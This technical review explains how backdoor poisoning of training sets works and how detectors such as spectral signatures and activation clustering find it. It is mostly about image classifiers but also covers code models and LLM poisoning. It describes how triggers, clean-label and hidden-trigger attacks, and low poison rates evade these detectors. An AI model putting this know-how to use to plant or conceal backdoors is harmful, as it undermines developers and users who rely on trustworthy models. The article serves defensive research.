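# Detecting Backdoors in Training Datasets: Methods, Adaptive Attacks and Auditable Requirements

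## How a backdoor enters a training set and how a detector looks for it

In a backdoor attack on a machine-learning model, the attacker puts a small number of altered examples, called poisoned samples, into the training set. A model trained on that set behaves normally unless its input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger, in which case it does what the attacker wants. This hidden behaviour is the backdoor. Researchers first planted backdoors in deep neural networks in 2017, and within about a year others had published detectors that search a training set for poisoned samples so that whoever trains the model can remove them. Most of this research concerns image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list, and the standard example is a road sign.

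### The stop sign with a sticker

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg started with 8,612 images of American traffic signs, sorted into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They copied some of the stop-sign images, pasted a picture of a sticker about the size of a Post-it note onto each copy, labelled the copies as speed limits and added them to the training set. They used three stickers (a yellow square, a bomb and a flower) and trained one model for each. On ordinary images, the three models averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% accuracy, against 90.0% for a model trained without the tampering. The backdoored models classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the stickered stop signs as speed limits. The researchers then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it stuck on it, and a backdoored model labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

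An ordinary test does not reveal the backdoor, because ordinary test images carry no stickers. Accuracy on clean images can still drop, however. The bomb model's accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a tester who checked each class separately might have caught. The drop is often smaller. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) covers much simpler models, trained on small greyscale pictures of digits and clothes. Their backdoors worked on 97% to 100% of triggered inputs, and the largest loss of ordinary accuracy on the clothing pictures was 3.3 percentage points, at 20% poisoning.

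A dataset detector cannot stop the attacker in *BadNets*, who trains the model and hands over the finished product, so the victim never sees the poisoned data. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) retells the stop-sign attack with a weaker attacker, who can alter some training samples and their labels but not the training process or the final model. This attacker could be a dishonest data curator, a crowdworker, or anyone who has compromised one of the developer's data sources. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) assumes the attacker also knows the network's architecture and training algorithm. Nearly all dataset detectors use this threat model.

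The defender in this threat model holds the whole dataset and does the training. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) compared this case with those where a third party runs the training or supplies the finished model, and found that the attacker controls least, and the defender most, when only the dataset comes from outside. But as *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out, the defender does not know whether the dataset contains any poison, how much there is, what the trigger looks like, or which label the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive (the target class, here "speed limit").

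An attacker doesn't need inside access to poison a dataset. Some very large image collections are lists of web links, and some of the linked domains have expired. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that an attacker could have bought enough of these domains to control 0.01% of such a collection. Whether 0.01% is a lot depends on the attack and on whether the poison rate is measured as a share of the whole training set or of the target class. In Tran and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of 50,000 small training photographs in ten equal classes, 250 poisoned images made up 0.5% of the whole set but 5% of the target class. That was enough for the model to put close to 90% of triggered test images in the target class, while its accuracy on the normal test stayed at 92% to 93%, the same as for a model trained on clean data.

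### Wrong labels and plausible labels

In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned images have visibly wrong labels, such as a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, showed how exposed these attacks are to detection. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images, ran it on 50,000 images of which 100 were poisoned, and ranked these by loss, a measure of how badly the classifier's prediction fits the given label. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, while a random 300 would contain fewer than one on average. This crude check misses about 80 poisoned images, but a person inspecting the 300 it selects would probably realise that something was wrong.

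In a clean-label attack, the poisoned samples keep plausible labels. For example, the attacker puts the sticker on real speed-limit signs and leaves them labelled as speed limits. Adding the sticker alone mostly fails, because the model can already recognise the sign from its ordinary features and so learns little about the sticker. Even when Tsipras and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the target class this way, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of the classes. To make the attack work, the attacker also distorts each poisoned image slightly, so that its ordinary features become harder to recognise and the trigger is easier to learn.

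People are bad at spotting poisoned samples. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected the output of 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the clean-label samples, whose images had been changed but whose labels had not. Clean-label poison is also harder for software to detect. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), the poisoned samples of many dirty-label attacks form a separate group in the network's internal representations, whereas clean-label poison tends to lie on or near the legitimate data.

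### Mean, covariance and the top singular vector

A neural network processes an image in layers, and each layer turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations. The list at one chosen layer, usually a late one, is the image's representation. Images that the network treats alike have similar representations. Real representations contain dozens, hundreds or more numbers, but two are enough for a diagram.

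In an invented example, ten images labelled "speed limit" are represented as points in a plane. Eight are real speed-limit signs, with two images at each of (3, 2), (1, 2), (2, 3) and (2, 1). The other two are stickered stop signs, both at (6, 6). The mean of the eight real signs is (2, 2), and adding the two stop signs moves the class mean to (2.8, 2.8).

Variance and covariance describe how the points spread around their mean. Each of the two numbers has a variance, the average squared distance from its mean. The pair has a covariance, the average product of the two deviations, which is positive when both numbers tend to be high together. Among the eight real signs, each variance is 0.5 and the covariance is zero, so the cloud is equally wide in every direction. Adding the two stop signs raises each variance to 2.96 and the covariance to 2.56, which stretches the cloud along the diagonal.

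The top singular vector is the direction of that stretch. To find it, one subtracts the mean from every representation, stacks the results as the rows of a matrix, and computes the unit vector along which the squared distances from the mean have the largest sum. (Some papers describe it as the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which is the same direction.) In the example it is the diagonal, where both numbers grow equally. The variance along it is 5.52, against 0.4 at right angles to it. Each image's score is its squared distance from the mean along this direction, so scoring requires no knowledge of the trigger. The real signs score 0.18 or 3.38, and each stop sign scores 20.48.

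The effect of poisoning is much less clear in real data than in the toy example. Tran and colleagues took the representations of CIFAR-10 birds and added those of planes that carried the trigger and were labelled as birds. The mean, a vector of length 79, moved by only 6. The top singular value, which measures the spread along the top singular vector, rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second rose from 1,116 to 1,207. The poison therefore shows up as extra spread in one direction, though the clean birds also spread widely. Plain distance from the mean would have picked out the stop signs in the toy example just as well, but with many dimensions, the harmless differences between clean images add up and can hide the one difference that matters. Tran and colleagues found that clean and poisoned images overlapped substantially when compared by the lengths of their whole representations, but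 separated clearly along the top singular vector.

### Train, extract, score, remove, retrain

Most dataset detectors share a workflow that begins with training a model on the suspect data, including any poisoned examples. The defender uses this model only to measure the data and doesn't need to deploy it. The model is useful because it has learned the backdoor. If a network relies on the sticker to classify an image as "speed limit", its activations will respond strongly to the sticker. Tran and colleagues also tried their method directly on the pixels, but the signal there was too weak to detect.

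Next the defender runs every training image through the model and saves its representation. The defender then scores the representations one class at a time, using the given labels. In the basic attack all the poisoned samples carry the target label, so they form a minority within a single class. Pooling the classes would hide that minority behind the much larger differences between stop signs, speed limits and warnings. Detectors differ most in how they compute the scores. The first two, both from 2018, are spectral signatures, which measures distance along the top singular vector, and activation clustering, which splits each class into two groups.

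The defender then removes the samples with suspicious scores and trains a new model from scratch on the rest. Choosing the threshold is difficult because the defender does not know how many samples are poisoned. Some methods require an upper limit on that number. Others calibrate the threshold on a trusted sample, a small set of examples known to be clean. When the scores are good, removal and retraining work very well. Yang and colleagues tested their detector, SCR, against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10. After removal and retraining, the backdoor worked on an average of 0.54% of triggered inputs. When they instead removed the same number of images from each class at random, it still worked on 93.56%. Ordinary accuracy after the SCR clean-up was 94.61%, compared with 94.97% for a model trained on unpoisoned data.

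All of this assumes latent separability, meaning that the clean and poisoned samples of a class form separate groups in the representations. The assumption is intuitive, at least for dirty-label attacks. Chen and colleagues point out that the network gives a real speed-limit sign and a stickered stop sign the same label for different reasons. The first has the features of a speed-limit sign, while the second has the features of a stop sign plus a sticker, and the activations should reflect the difference. But nothing guarantees that the groups will separate. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues more generally that finding backdoored examples without any assumptions is ill-defined, so every defence must assume something about the data or the attack. An attacker who knows what the defence assumes can try to violate it. An attack designed with knowledge of the detector it must evade is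 called an adaptive attack, and researchers have built several that deliberately blur the two groups.

### Counting hits and false alarms

A detector's detection rate, also called the true positive rate or the elimination rate, is the share of poisoned samples that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of clean samples that it flags, which some papers call the sacrifice rate because the defender gives those samples up. Neither rate means much without the other. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector named SCALE-UP on a training set of handwritten digits whose largest class was 100 times the size of its smallest. SCALE-UP flagged 100% of the poisoned samples, but also 84.3% of the clean ones. At a ratio of 200 to one, its detection rate dropped to 0.1%.

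The attack success rate measures the model, not the detector. It is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Tsipras and colleagues count only inputs from outside the target class. This is sensible because, if the target class is "speed limit", a model that classifies a stickered speed-limit sign correctly gives no evidence that the trigger worked. A high detection rate does not ensure a low attack success rate after retraining. If a handful of poisoned samples is enough to plant the backdoor, a detector can catch nearly all the poisoned samples and still miss enough to plant it.

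These percentages can also mislead in a way familiar from medical screening. Suppose a detector screens a training set of 50,000 samples with a detection rate of 99.7% and a false-positive rate of 2%. These rates are realistic for a strong detector, since SCR averaged 99.71% and 1.96% on CIFAR-10.

| Poisoned samples in the set | Poisoned samples flagged | Clean samples flagged | Share of flags that are right |
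|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (1% of the whole set) | about 499 | 990 | about 1 in 3 |
| 50 (0.1%) | about 50 | 999 | about 1 in 21 |
| 5 (0.01%) | about 5 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 200 |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. The rows differ in how much poison the set contains, but false alarms stay near 1,000 because almost all of the data is clean.

The bottom row is realistic. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) describes an attack on face recognition that used black-framed glasses as the trigger and succeeded more than 90% of the time with about 0.01% of the whole set poisoned. For language models the rate can be far lower. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at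 every model size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, there were some 155 million of them, and a detector with a 2% false-positive rate would raise roughly 12,000 false alarms for every poisoned document.

The table treats the false-positive rate as fixed, but for some detectors it varies. SCR first looks for suspicious classes and flags samples only within those, and on three unpoisoned datasets it flagged nothing. But when it singles out one class of CIFAR-10, all its false alarms fall in that class, so a false-positive rate of 2% across all clean images means wrongly flagging about a fifth of the class's roughly 5,000 images. It is also unclear whether SCR would keep its detection rate with only five poisoned samples to find. The lowest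 poison rate in the main comparison by Yang and colleagues was 0.1% of the whole set, ten times higher.

How much false alarms matter depends on what the flags are for. A developer who only wants a clean model can delete 1,000 good images out of 50,000 with little effect on the model. But someone who wants to know whether an attack took place, as an auditor usually does, learns little from a list in which one flag in 200 is right, because the same detector would produce a list much like it for a clean dataset. The auditor also has to rely on the developer's account of what was run and what was removed. Three questions therefore apply to each detector: how it arrives at its flags, whether it still works against an attacker who has read the paper describing it, and whether an outsider could check that a developer ran it properly and acted on the result.

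## Spectral signatures

The spectral-signature method of Tran and colleagues finds the direction in which a class's representations spread most, ranks the images by how far out they lie in that direction, and removes the highest-ranked images. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that researchers still routinely test new attacks against this method and activation clustering.

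### The algorithm

The defender starts with the suspect training set, an untrained network and an upper bound on the number of poisoned images. After training the network on the whole set, the defender takes the classes one at a time:

1. Run the class's n images through the network, save each representation (a list of d numbers) and average them to get the class mean.
2. Subtract the mean from every representation and stack the results as the rows of an n × d matrix.
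3. Compute the matrix's top right singular vector, v, which is the direction of greatest spread.
4. Score each image by multiplying its centred representation with v (the dot product) and squaring the result.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned images.

The defender then puts the remaining images of all classes back together and trains a new network from random starting weights.

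Step 4 squares the result because the sign of v is arbitrary, so the poisoned images can end up on either side of the mean. The extra half in step 5 allows for clean images that score higher than some of the poisoned ones. In the earlier toy example, with eight real speed-limit signs and two stickered stop signs, a defender who assumes two poisoned images removes three: both stop signs and one real speed-limit sign. The defender doesn't know the target class, so the stop-sign and warning classes also lose three images each.

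### How far apart the groups must be

Tran and colleagues prove a condition under which this ranking is sure to work. They treat the target class as a mixture, with a share 1 − ε clean and a share ε poisoned, and assume that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. If the squared distance between the two groups' means is at least 6σ²/ε, then some threshold on the distance from the class mean along v puts less than a share ε of each group on the wrong side. In the toy example, σ² is 0.5 and ε is 0.2, so the squared distance has to be at least 15, and it is 32.

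The proof starts from Chebyshev's inequality, by which at most a fraction σ²/t² of any distribution with variance σ² lies more than t from its mean. Setting t = σ/√ε makes that fraction ε. So if the two means are at least 2σ/√ε apart along some direction, a threshold midway between them misclassifies at most about a fraction ε of each group. The line joining the two means is such a direction, but the defender does not know this direction and has only v.

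It remains to show that v points close enough to that line. The variance of the mixture along any direction has three parts: the clean group's own variance times 1 − ε, the poisoned group's own variance times ε, and ε(1 − ε) times the squared gap between the means along that direction. On the diagonal of the toy example these come to 0.4, 0 and 5.12, which add up to the 5.52 found earlier. By definition, v has at least as much variance as the line between the means. The groups' own spread can account for at most σ² of it, so the rest must come from the gap as it appears along v. Working this through, v keeps at least two thirds of the squared distance, which is 4σ²/ε, and its square root is the 2σ/√ε that the Chebyshev step needs. (Tran and colleagues state this step with a 2 in place of the 4, which would be too weak, but their own inequalities give the 4.)

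With σ = 1, the sufficient distance is about 11 when 5% of the target class is poisoned, 24 at 1% and 77 at 0.1%. A smaller poisoned group adds less to the variance, so it has to be further from the clean examples to determine v.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because Chebyshev's inequality must cover distributions of any shape. At ε = 5%, it guarantees only that no more than 5% of a group lies beyond about 4.5σ, whereas in a bell-shaped distribution fewer than one point in 100,000 lies that far out. If both groups were bell-shaped and equally wide in every direction, a distance of about 4σ would be enough at 5%, instead of 11σ. The lemma also applies to whole distributions. For a finite training set, Tran and colleagues raise the constant from 6 to 10 and require a number of samples that grows with the number of dimensions divided by ε. Image classes with 5,000 members and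 thousands of dimensions are unlikely to have enough samples.

### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Tran and colleagues picked eight pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, four by hand and four at random. For each pair they generated triggers (a single pixel, an X or an L) with random colours and positions. They stamped a trigger on 250 or 500 images of the first class, relabelled them as the second class and added them to its 5,000 images. The network was a ResNet, a standard design for image classifiers, and the representations came from its second-to-last block. They measured the attack success rate on 1,000 triggered test images. The paper uses one symbol for both the true number of poisoned images and the defender's upper bound, so the two were apparently equal in these tests.

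| Target class | Poisoned images added | Attack success before removal | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining | Same test on a clean-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cat | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Deer | 250 | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
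| Deer | 500 | 99.9% | 0 | 1.6% | 1.0% |

The full results for this network cover 36 runs. In 20 of them, removal left no poisoned images, and after retraining the attack success rate was never more than 1.5 percentage points above that of a clean-trained network. Even in the worst run, the 57 of 250 poisoned images left in the bird class were too few to implant the backdoor again. The method worked better against stronger backdoors. In runs where the attack succeeded at least 95% of the time before removal, at most four poisoned images remained. Results with a second network design, VGG, were similar, with at most 23 of 500 poisoned images left.

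Tran and colleagues tested whether a class with more natural variety would hide poison better. They merged cats and dogs into one class called "pets" and added poisoned cars to it. The method removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. When they put poisoned pets in the car class instead, at most six poisoned images remained.

The singular values show what the method was detecting. Adding poisoned cars to the cat class raised the top singular value from 1,017 to 1,884, a larger increase than poisoned planes caused in the bird class, while the second rose only from 892 to 1,031. With 500 poisoned images in the class, the singular values and the shifts in the means imply that clean and poisoned images are about 5.6σ apart for cats and 4σ for birds, if σ is the clean images' spread along the direction in which they vary most. The lemma requires about 8σ at this poison rate, so the method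 can work well where its guarantee does not apply.

### Why pixels are not enough

The method fails on raw pixels, even when Tran and colleagues turn off the random flips and shifts normally applied in training, so that the trigger always sits in the same place. In the lemma's terms, the distance between the groups is too small relative to σ. Photographs of birds differ in background, lighting and pose across thousands of pixel values, while a one-pixel trigger changes three of them. The top singular vector therefore captures the ordinary differences between photographs.

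Training changes the ratio because the network learns to respond strongly to the trigger and less to uninformative backgrounds. This separates the poisoned images from the clean ones in the later layers. It also explains why strong backdoors were easier to remove than weak ones.

The choice of layer is less settled. Several of the later layers worked, and Tran and colleagues reported results for the layer where the method removed the most poisoned images on average. A defender cannot choose a layer that way, because that requires knowing which images are poisoned.

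### When there is less poison

Other researchers have had worse results with 250 poisoned images. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, reran the method on CIFAR-10 with trucks labelled as deer and a one-pixel trigger. Removal and retraining cut the attack success rate from 94.2% to 0.4% with 500 poisoned trucks, but only from 89.0% to 88.0% with 250. With 125, the rate rose from 62.7% to 83.4%. Hayase and colleagues attribute the rise to the method removing clean images instead of poisoned ones, though chance differences between training runs may explain part of it. One of their clean-label attacks showed a similar drop in performance, with the method catching all of 250 poisoned images but only one of 125.

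The variance formula from the lemma's proof suggests why the failure is so sudden. In the bird class with 500 poisoned planes, the variance along v was about 473, of which the gap between the two groups contributed about 384. Among the clean birds alone, the largest variance in any direction was about 285. With 250 planes at the same distance, the gap would contribute only about 210, for a total near 300, barely above that of the clean birds. With a little less poison, v would turn towards some natural difference between birds, and the scores would measure that difference instead of the poison. Hayase and colleagues found that poison commonly lies in directions where clean images vary little, and their detector first corrects for the uneven clean variance.

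Tran and colleagues' success with 250 images is consistent with this, because the two papers used different triggers and mostly different class pairs, and 250 is probably close to the number at which the method stops working on this network.

### A quota set in advance

The defender sets how many images the method removes. A defender who assumes that CIFAR-10 contains 500 poisoned images removes 750 from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 in all. Even if these include all 500 poisoned images, only one in 15 of the removed images is poisoned.

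On a clean dataset, every sample the method flags is a false positive. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran the method on an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 set. It removed 15.0% of the images, which is what the quota yields for an assumed 500 poisoned images. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.9% after retraining. A developer might accept that loss for the sake of safety, but an auditor cannot tell from the number of flags whether an attack took place, because the defender fixed that number beforehand.

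Underestimating the number of poisoned images is worse for the developer than overestimating it. If the defender assumes 100 and there are 250, removing 1.5 times the estimate, or 150 images, leaves at least 100 poisoned images in the class however good the scores are. Users of the open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox face the same problem, because its *art.defences.detector.poison* module takes the expected poison share as a setting. The default is 33%, with the usual multiplier of 1.5, so a user who changes neither will have about half the data flagged.

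### Hidden triggers

In the attacks described so far, the training images contain the trigger. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, built poisoned images that don't. They start with a correctly labelled image of the target class and change each pixel value by less than 16, on a scale of 0 to 255, so that the image's representation moves close to that of a triggered image from another class. To a person, the altered image still looks like an ordinary member of the target class. The attacker reveals the trigger only when using it against the finished model.

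Saha and colleagues tested this on ten random pairs of ImageNet categories, with 100 poisoned and 800 clean images in the target class. The attack cut the model's accuracy on triggered images of the other class from 98.7% to 43.7%. They then ran spectral signatures on the target class alone, so the defender didn't have to identify it, and removed the 135 highest-scoring images. In eight of the ten pairs, none of the removed images was poisoned. In the other two, the method found 55 and 8 of the 100 poisoned images.

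Removing 135 of the 900 images at random would have caught 15 poisoned ones on average, so the method did worse than chance in nine of the ten pairs. The poisoned images must have been closer to the class mean along v than most clean ones.

However, the set-up favoured the attacker. Saha and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a pre-trained network, so the representations never adapted to the poison or amplified the trigger. The detection method relies on that amplification. They also tried an attack in which the last three layers were retrained. It was weaker, leaving 65% accuracy on triggered images against 50% when only the last layer changed, but they report no detection results for it. The result still matters in practice, because fitting a new last layer to an existing network is a common way to build a classifier and takes little compute.

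### Retuning the method for code

Programming tools increasingly use language models trained on public source code, which anyone can contribute to. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) points out that poisoned code may not stand out along one direction the way poisoned images do, because representations of code are more varied. A common adaptation therefore scores each sample on the top ten singular vectors instead of one, and still removes the highest-scoring share of samples, equal to 1.5 times the poison rate.

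*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) examines how well these defaults work. The models in the study write short descriptions of Python functions, and the backdoor makes them describe any triggered function as "This function is load from the disk safely." The three kinds of trigger were a fixed piece of code that does nothing, randomly varied code that does nothing, and changes tailored to each function. The paper calls the third kind adaptive, meaning that it adapts to the code rather than to a detector. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the whole training set poisoned.

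For each of nine attacks, they tried 28 settings, varying the number of singular vectors from 1 to 50, the model that supplied the representations, and the share of data removed (10% or 15%). The table gives the attack success rate after removal and retraining, first with the default setting and then with the best one they found.

| Trigger | 1% of the whole set poisoned | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
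| Fixed | 0% / 0% | 98.25% / 28.07% | 100% / 42.11% |
| Random | 0% / 0% | 100% / 4.29% | 100% / 99.02% |
| Tailored | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 38.95% / 13.68% |

Tuning lowered the attack success rate in five of the nine cases. Le and colleagues count six cases in which the default was not the best setting, and report an average improvement of 41.67 percentage points across those six. They picked the best settings by retraining a model for each setting and attacking it with the known trigger. A defender who needs this method would not know the trigger, because otherwise they could search the data for it. These figures are therefore an upper limit on what tuning could achieve in practice.

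The study's clearest finding about settings is that using more singular vectors helps when only 1% of the data is poisoned. At that level, the attack success rate after clean-up averaged 10.8% with ten or more vectors and 97.8% with three or fewer. This is consistent with CIFAR-10, where a small amount of poison no longer determines the top direction but may still show up in a lower one. At 5% and 10%, fewer vectors did slightly better, but the differences are well within the study's margins of error.

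The right setting depends on the poison rate, which Le and colleagues acknowledge the defender does not know. As a rough guide, they suggest that the data may be heavily poisoned if a model scores much higher on the defender's own test data than expected from published results. In their experiments, the standard quality score rose from 17.7 to about 26 when 10% of the data was poisoned. However, the score rises this way only if the test data contains the same poison.

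They also found that the detection rate poorly predicts whether the backdoor survives. Across all settings, its rank correlation with the success of the defence was 0.31, where 1 means the two always rise together. The correlation was 0.76 for the share of clean samples among those kept. One reason for the difference is that the same detection rate leaves ten times as many poisoned samples behind at 10% poisoning as at 1%. A real defender can't compute either measure, because both require knowing which samples are poisoned.

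Le and colleagues also tested a newer model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1% of the data poisoned. Using 50 singular vectors instead of 10 cut the attack success rate from 25% to 12.5% for the tailored trigger and from 100% to 50% for the random one. These round numbers suggest that the test used very few triggered inputs, and for the random trigger both settings left the same share of poison in the data, so the improvement may be partly luck. For the fixed trigger, both settings removed more than 90% of the poisoned samples, but the attack still worked every time.

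## Activation clustering

The activation-clustering method of Chen and colleagues splits a class into two groups and tests whether either looks poisoned. It can therefore label a class as free of poison, whereas spectral signatures removes a preset quota of examples.

### Splitting each class in two

The method begins as spectral signatures does, with a network trained on the suspect data and a saved representation for every sample, here taken from the last hidden layer, just before the output. For each class, the defender then takes these steps:

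1. Compress each sample's activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis (ICA).
2. Divide the compressed samples into two clusters with an algorithm called k-means.
3. Test whether either cluster is poisoned.

Chen and colleagues use only the last hidden layer because adding earlier layers made detection worse on handwritten digits. They need to compress the activations because k-means relies on distances, and near and far points are hard to tell apart in thousands of dimensions. ICA finds directions in which the data vary as independently as possible, while the more common principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions of greatest spread, starting with the top singular vector. ICA worked better in their tests, and six or fourteen components did about as well as ten.

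K-means starts with two provisional centres, assigns each point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. In the earlier toy example, it puts the eight real speed-limit signs in one cluster and the two stickered stop signs in the other. Without the stop signs, k-means still returns two clusters, with four real signs in each, because the number of clusters is set in advance. The split alone is therefore not evidence of poisoning.

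### Three tests for a poisoned cluster

Exclusionary reclassification removes a cluster from the training set, trains a new network on the rest, and uses it to classify the removed samples. A network that has never seen stickered stop signs labelled as speed limits should recognise them as stop signs, and should still classify real speed-limit signs correctly. The score is the number of removed samples that get their given label, divided by the number that get the most common other label. If 10 of 500 removed images labelled as speed limits are classified as speed limits and 480 as stop signs, the score is 10/480, or about 0.02. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a cluster as poisoned when the score is below 1. The test also identifies the class the poison came from, but it requires extra training.

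Comparing cluster sizes is much cheaper. Chen and colleagues found that k-means put over 99% of the poison in a different cluster from the clean data, and that clean classes tended to split more evenly. The defender therefore flags the smaller cluster if its share of the class is below some limit. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* tested a limit of 35% on CIFAR-10, adding relabelled images with a white square to a class of 5,000:

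| Poisoned images added | Share of the target class | Below 35%? | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.1% | Yes | 91.6% |
| 2,500 | 33.3% | Yes | 96.0% |
| 5,000 | 50% | No | 0% |

In the last row, the test flagged nothing in any of five runs, although the backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered inputs. If k-means separated the two groups, each cluster held about half the class, so neither counted as small. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, in five runs that differed only in their random seed, the test flagged nothing in three and flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images in the other two.

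The third test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each point, let *a* be its average distance to the other points in its cluster and *b* its average distance to the points in the other cluster. The point's score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, and the silhouette score is the average over all points. It is 0.80 for the toy example with the stop signs and 0.45 without them. Real activations score far lower. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 or, if the defender has a trusted sample, a threshold calibrated on it.

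They published the scores for ten classes from their experiments, each in a poisoned and a clean version, which allows a direct comparison of the tests:

| Test | Poisoned classes caught, out of 10 | Clean classes wrongly flagged, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Reclassification score below 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Smaller cluster below 35% of the class | 10 | 2 |
| Silhouette score above 0.10 | 8 | 3 |
| Silhouette score of at least 0.15 | 7 | 0 |

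Reclassification separates poisoned classes from clean ones far better than the other tests. The highest score for a poisoned class was 0.13, and the lowest for a clean one was 3.54. The size test barely separates them. Two clean classes split 30/70, while a class of warning signs with 30% poison split 29/71. The warning-sign class had a silhouette score of 0.09 with or without the poison.

All three tests depend on k-means having isolated the poison, which becomes less likely as the poison rate falls. K-means searches for the split that most reduces the squared distances to the cluster centres. Cutting a bell-shaped clean group in half along its widest direction, where its variance is σ², reduces the average squared distance by about 0.64σ². Separating a poisoned share ε at distance D reduces it by ε(1 − ε)D². Separating the poison is therefore the better split only if D is more than about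 3.7σ when 5% of the class is poisoned, 8σ at 1% and 25σ at 0.1%. ICA usually rescales the data, which changes these figures but not the trend.

### Digits, road signs and film reviews

Chen and colleagues first tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They inverted a few pixels in the bottom right corner of some images and labelled each altered image as the next digit up, with nines becoming zeros. With 10% of each class poisoned, the method classified 99.97% of the samples correctly as clean or poisoned. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged samples that were actually poisoned, was 99.96%. Results at 15% and 33% poisoning were nearly identical. Clustering the raw pixels instead gave F1 scores of 15.8% at 10% poisoning and 86.4% at 33%.

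The second dataset, LISA, contains traffic signs cut from video taken by a moving car. The attacker poisoned it with the sticky-note attack from *BadNets*. The third contains film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, and the attacker added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. The method made no errors on the signs with 15% or 33% of the target class poisoned, or on the reviews with 10% poisoned.

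These poison rates are high. Tran and colleagues planted backdoors by poisoning about 5% of the target class, which is lower than any rate in the experiments on MNIST, LISA and the reviews. Chen and colleagues could not plant a backdoor for the traffic signs with 10% or less poisoned.

They also tested whether natural variety within a class would cause k-means to make errors. They merged sevens, eights and nines into one class and poisoned it with fours, fives and sixes. Separately, they poisoned the zeros with sevens, eights and nines. They also poisoned the warning signs, a class that ranges from pedestrian crossings to road dips, with both stop signs and speed limit signs. The lowest F1 score in these tests was 99.68%.

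Their explanation is that training teaches the network to distinguish fours from sevens, but not sevens from eights when both have the same label. Poisoned fours therefore keep activations close to those of ordinary fours, while the activations of the merged digits blend together. They saw no obvious way for an attacker to prevent this without controlling the training, although researchers later developed adaptive attacks that do. The explanation also implies that the method is weak against clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned samples really belong to the target class.

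Clustering can fail to separate examples with subtle triggers even when those examples are mislabeled. Guo and colleagues describe later work in which k-means failed to separate the poisoned examples in a one-pixel attack on CIFAR-10. The researchers replaced k-means with a Gaussian mixture model, which fits several bell-shaped groups to the data and chooses their number automatically.

### Evidence for a human reviewer

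A person can inspect a flagged cluster before deleting any samples. For images, Chen and colleagues average the images in each cluster and arrange thumbnails of them in a mosaic. The mosaic of flagged images labelled as speed limits plainly shows stop signs with sticky notes on them. For text, they list the words that characterise each cluster. Among the reviews labelled negative, the cluster of 4,798 had words such as "bad" and "dull", while the cluster of 479 had the attacker's signature along with "good" and "funni", a shortened form of "funny".

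Once a reviewer knows the true class, the defender can correct the labels and continue training instead of starting again. On MNIST with 33% poison, this took 14 passes through the relabelled samples, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset. Error rates on a mix of clean and triggered test images fell from 31–35% to at most 1.6%.

Chen and colleagues gave examples of these summaries but did not test how well reviewers judge them. The examples are also easy cases, because the poison carries wrong labels and a visible trigger. A mosaic of clean-label poison would show images that look as if they belong, and professional annotators mostly missed such images in the experiment described earlier.

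The method has been available as open-source software since 2018. IBM Research's announcement, *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0*, included sample code for a complete run and listed coping with adaptive attackers as a key next step. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) shows the mosaics the software makes, in which one cluster of "fives" consists of fours with a small dot in the corner. The current version of the toolbox also returns a report and a list that marks every training sample as clean or poisoned, and it can save the mosaics and three-dimensional plots of the clusters. A developer could keep these for an auditor.

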